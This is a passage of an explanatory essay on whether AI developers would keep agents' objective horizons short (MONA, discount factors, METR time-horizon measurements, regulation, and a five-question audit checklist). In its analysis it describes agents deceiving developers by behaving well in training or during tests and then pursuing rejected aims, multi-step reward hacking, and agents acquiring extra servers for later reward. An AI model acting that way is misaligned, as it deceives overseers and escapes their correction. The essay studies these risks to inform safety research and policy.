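Camera Dropbox comes closest to combining a long-range model with a short objective. Farquhar and colleagues used the game's exact rules to calculate values over the whole episode, and the agent maximised one step of reward and approval based on those values. A next test could replace the rules with a learned world model to see whether the one-step agent learns to exploit the model's errors, which the approval would then contain instead of random noise.

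## Whether developers would keep horizons short

MONA stopped multi-step reward hacking by shortening the horizon of the agent's objective, which usually lowered measured reward somewhat. Whether developers would accept that reduction depends on how much safety they expect in return and on what their customers pay for.

### Why a short objective might be safer

An agent that gains nothing from distant outcomes has less reason to acquire resources or to deceive people for a later benefit. Suppose an office agent can give up 1 point of reward now to obtain extra servers, which would earn it 0.1 points on every step from step 50 onwards. With a discount factor of γ, the servers are worth 0.1 × γ⁵⁰/(1−γ) to the agent now. This is about 6 points when γ = 0.99, so the agent takes the servers. When γ = 0.9 it is about 0.005 points, which is less than the agent would give up, so it doesn't take them.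 Neither agent has a goal of owning servers, and the first takes them only because they help it earn reward later.

*Open Problems with Myopia*, a forum post for alignment researchers, describes deception as sacrificing reward now for reward later. An agent with aims that its developers would reject might behave well throughout training so that they release it, then pursue those aims. An agent that never trades present reward for future reward has no obvious reason to deceive them in this way.

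In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) use similar reasoning to propose that governments forbid developers to build long-term planning agents above some level of capability. They argue that long-term planning agents in general have an incentive to deceive people and thwart human control, and that tests are unlikely to reveal this in a sufficiently capable agent. One likely reason is that an agent that recognises a test can behave well until it is over.

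### Where the argument can fail

*Open Problems with Myopia* warns that myopic training, which uses a short-term objective, doesn't guarantee myopic cognition, in which the agent itself cares only about the near future. An agent that wants approval for its current step and one that wants to stay in use for years might act identically in training and earn the same reward.

The post describes a simple environment in which pressing a button earns an agent 1 point in the current episode but loses it 10 in the next. A short-sighted agent, which cares only about the current episode, should press the button. Ordinary training keeps episodes independent, so it would never show that an agent cares about later ones.

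But even a short-sighted agent might not press. Suppose it expects its earlier and later selves to reason exactly as it does. If they all press, each gains 1 and loses 10, and if none press, each gets 0, so not pressing looks 9 points better even to an agent that cares only about its own episode. Uncertainty can have a similar effect. If pressing takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000, an agent that sees more than a 10% chance of being past that step should not press. Similarly, an agent that can't tell training from real use might behave deceptively in case the deception benefits it.

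These cases arise only if an agent reasons about its other selves or its place in time. Dreamer and TD-MPC cannot do this, but a large language model might. A reply to *Open Problems with Myopia* argues that, in suitable training environments, common training methods would teach reward-seeking agents not to cooperate with their other selves, though it still counts uncertainty about time and place as a concern.

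Long-term goals could also appear after training. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers AIs that mainly seek reward or continued use. One of them might develop an ambitious goal by chance, or because someone gives it an unusually ambitious task, and the goal might then spread through persistent memory or shared context. Small rewards are often enough to satisfy such AIs, so a person trying to seize power could use them to get the AIs' help.

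These objections weaken the guarantee more than they weaken the original argument. Training with γ = 0.9 still gives an agent almost no reward for taking the servers, which is better than training that rewards it for doing so.

### Short plans are cheap and assure little

Developers already keep decision-time plans short without any safety rule, because extra steps add delay, computation and model error. Games such as Go and chess are the main exception.

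Speed also helps sell a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a 2026 language model announcement, reports that the model scores 72.6% on a test of computer use at roughly 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. A developer competing on such figures has its own reason to cut any deliberation that doesn't improve the result.

However, a short plan does little for safety when the value function includes distant reward. Suppose the office agent has a three-step plan, γ = 0.99 and an accurate value function. It gets no reward from the servers within those three steps, but the value of the state with the servers is about 6.2 points higher than that of the state without them, so the planner takes them. The agent would also take them with a one-step plan, or if it acted directly from a policy trained on the same values.

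A legal cap on planning steps would therefore be a small burden for developers whose agents use a value function, and it would leave the incentive in place. It would shorten the objective only for planners without a value function, such as PlaNet.

### The pull towards longer objectives

Developers find short objectives harder to accept because customers usually want long-term results. In the report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith gives the example of a company that wants the highest possible profit in a year's time. Even efforts to make AI harmless involve long-term outcomes, since a laboratory wants its model to refuse to help build a bomb whether the bomb would go off tomorrow or in ten years.

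Laboratories are also aiming for longer tasks. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its systems can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, and that it hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The GPT-6 Astra announcement encourages customers to delegate tasks to the model.

The same delays make long objectives hard to train. If it takes a year to find out whether a research direction worked, the agent must wait a year to learn from each attempt. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

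Developers will therefore probably face the most pressure to lengthen horizons on tasks with many steps and a quick, automatic check at the end. An agent might take 2,000 actions to write a program that a computer can test in a minute. Rewarding only the finished program gives the agent an objective that spans all 2,000 actions, although the episode may last only an hour or two.

### Approval, stages and gaming

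Human approval could replace some of the foresight that a short objective removes. Carlsmith imagines a person who wants to make a billion dollars within a year, legally and ethically. The person can't devise a plan but can recognise a good next step. An AI whose only objective is approval for its current suggestion would do best by suggesting steps that lead to the billion dollars, even though the plan covers a year.

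Carlsmith lists four reasons for doubt about approving an AI's work step by step. Some tasks may be too hard to check even one step at a time. Developers may be unable to control which goals an AI ends up with. Someone could turn a powerful short-sighted AI into a long-term optimiser fairly easily. Step-by-step approval also may not keep up with direct training on long-term results. Carlsmith considers all four reasons fair but still thinks this approach is a good deal safer than giving an AI a long-term goal. Much alignment research, such as finding bugs or running short experiments, may not need long-term goals.

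Approval can also fail because the overseer sees too much or too little. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes an agent that plans to write a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. An overseer who reads the novel may be persuaded by it and approve the plan, while one who doesn't read it can't judge its effects well. An overseer who rejects anything unclear limits the agent to actions with immediate, easily explained benefits.

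Approving each stage of a task takes a lot of human time during training. Suppose a developer trains on 10,000 tasks with 16 stages each, and a person needs ten minutes to judge a stage. The reviews would take almost 27,000 hours, or about 13 years of full-time work, for a single pass through the tasks. An automatic test of the finished product takes almost no human time by comparison. Developers would probably use other AI models as overseers, which would reduce the human time needed but let the agent exploit the overseers' mistakes.

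Work is easier to split into stages when each stage has its own test. A software agent could earn one reward for a design that passes review and another for code that passes its tests. This shortens the objective only if the design work gets no credit for how well the code later works. Otherwise, the objective covers both stages.

Reducing reward gaming gives developers a more direct reason to keep objectives short-term. A developer that tests finished products independently would notice that MONA produced better code in its programming task, while one that tracks only the training reward would see a lower score.

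Developers therefore seem most likely to keep objectives short where an overseer can easily judge each stage and gaming the objective does visible damage, and least likely to do so where the steps are hard to judge but a computer can check the result. Carlsmith thinks people may well train AIs with long-term goals even if safer methods could do the necessary work.

### What a rule would have to limit

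Regulation could change this calculation, because a developer loses less by keeping horizons short if its competitors must do the same. The proposal by Cohen and colleagues includes mandatory reporting and controls on production. To cover the agents in the earlier sections, the rule would have to define "long-term" by how far ahead rewards count. A definition based on the number of steps in a plan would miss DreamerV3, which looks no steps ahead when it acts but has an objective horizon of 333 steps.

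The policy paper *Position* (2025) argues for regulating agents by how long a sequence of actions they carry out autonomously, rather than by the computing power used to train them. Inspectors can observe these sequences without access to the training process. But an agent that pauses for permission every ten actions could still have an objective that covers thousands, and an agent that learned each stage separately can carry out a long sequence. Limiting sequence length is useful in itself because it restricts how much an agent can do before a person intervenes, but the length is weak evidence of the agent's objective.

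### How long a task agents can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measurements of task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. The length is the time a human expert needs. METR runs an agent six times on each task, mostly in software, and fits a curve that can be written as

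P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, an agent with a 40-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of 10-hour tasks.

METR's earlier set of tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presented an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

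The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than their exact lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's earlier data to include the uncertainty in human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The same proportional increase in horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

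Agents do less well on ordinary work inside a laboratory. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without human help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting a METR-style curve through the midpoints of the two October bands gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. This is a rough estimate because it uses only two points. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that forecasts based on METR's measurements greatly overstate what agents achieve in real work. Its ratios imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI, close to the 16 minutes estimated here.

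Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the kind of work. Most of METR's earlier tasks were self-contained and had clear criteria that a computer could check, whereas real projects depend on context and judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Automatic checks are hardest to find for these kinds of work, so the pressure to train on delayed outcomes may grow.

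### Day-long work without day-long returns

Task length measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. It is distinct from the planning horizon, the objective horizon, and the time an agent spends working. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Suppose an agent learns to do half-hour stages of software work, with a reward at the end of each stage and no credit from later ones. To do a longer job, it writes notes at the end of each stage and reads them at the start of the next. If each stage succeeds 95% of the time and one failure ruins the job, the agent has an even chance of completing about 13 stages, or almost 7 hours of human work. Raising the success rate to 97.5% extends this to about 27 stages, or almost 14 hours, so the measured task length doubles even though the objective still ends after one stage.

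*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tests the model without letting it write out its reasoning, and puts its 50% horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. That is roughly a hundredth of the same model's horizon as an agent, which is a working week. The task sets differ, so the ratio is only approximate, but such a large gap suggests that the length of task an agent can complete depends heavily on what it can write down and reread.

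Conversely, an agent that fails at most day-long tasks may still have learned from rewards at the end of day-long episodes. Measurements of task length can't distinguish the two training methods, and public information about training rarely settles the question. The GPT-6 Astra announcement credits reinforcement learning among other advances, but is too general to show the time horizon over which training rewarded the model. METR had unusual access to Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Details of how to train models for long tasks would presumably be just as sensitive.

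### Checking a claim that a system is short-horizon

A buyer, auditor or regulator can test such a claim with five questions.

1. Which length does the developer limit? It could be the number of planning steps, the length of imagined rollouts, the episode, the time before a person must approve, or the span of rewards that count. Only the last of these directly limits the objective.

2. Does the agent use a value function or another estimate of later success? If it does, the auditor should ask what the estimate predicts and which outcomes it was fitted to. A score for the current step alone is compatible with a short objective, while a forecast of the final result usually isn't. Approval from an overseer is a special case, because it can take the future into account without rewarding the agent for what later happens.

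3. What discount factor did training use, and where did credit stop? The discount factor has to come with the length of a step, since 100 steps could mean two seconds or two days. With γ = 1, the formula 1/(1−γ) gives no finite horizon, and the objective extends to the end of the episode. A hard boundary between stages is a stricter limit than a low discount factor.

4. Can memory or repeated calls extend the agent's reach? Saved notes, shared files and a program that restarts the agent with the same goal can turn many short sessions into one long project. The auditor should also check whether the agent continues to learn while in use, because later results could then reward earlier actions.

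5. What happens when the developer lifts the limit? A large rise in measured reward shows how much pressure there will be to remove it. Independent tests are needed to tell whether the extra reward comes from better work or from gaming. If nothing changes, the limit may not have been restricting the agent at all, perhaps because a value function or a set of notes already did the same job.

Suppose a company calls its purchasing agent short-horizon because it plans five steps ahead and every session ends after an hour. The company trained the agent's value function on profit over the following quarter, and the agent keeps a file of supplier contacts between sessions. Lengthening the plan to 20 steps does not change its profit. The agent has a short plan and short sessions, but it pursues a three-month objective. To make the claim true, the company would have to replace the quarterly value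 function with a score for each purchase, retrain the agent, and stop later profits from changing that score. Deleting the contacts file would limit what the agent can carry between sessions, but would not by itself shorten the objective.
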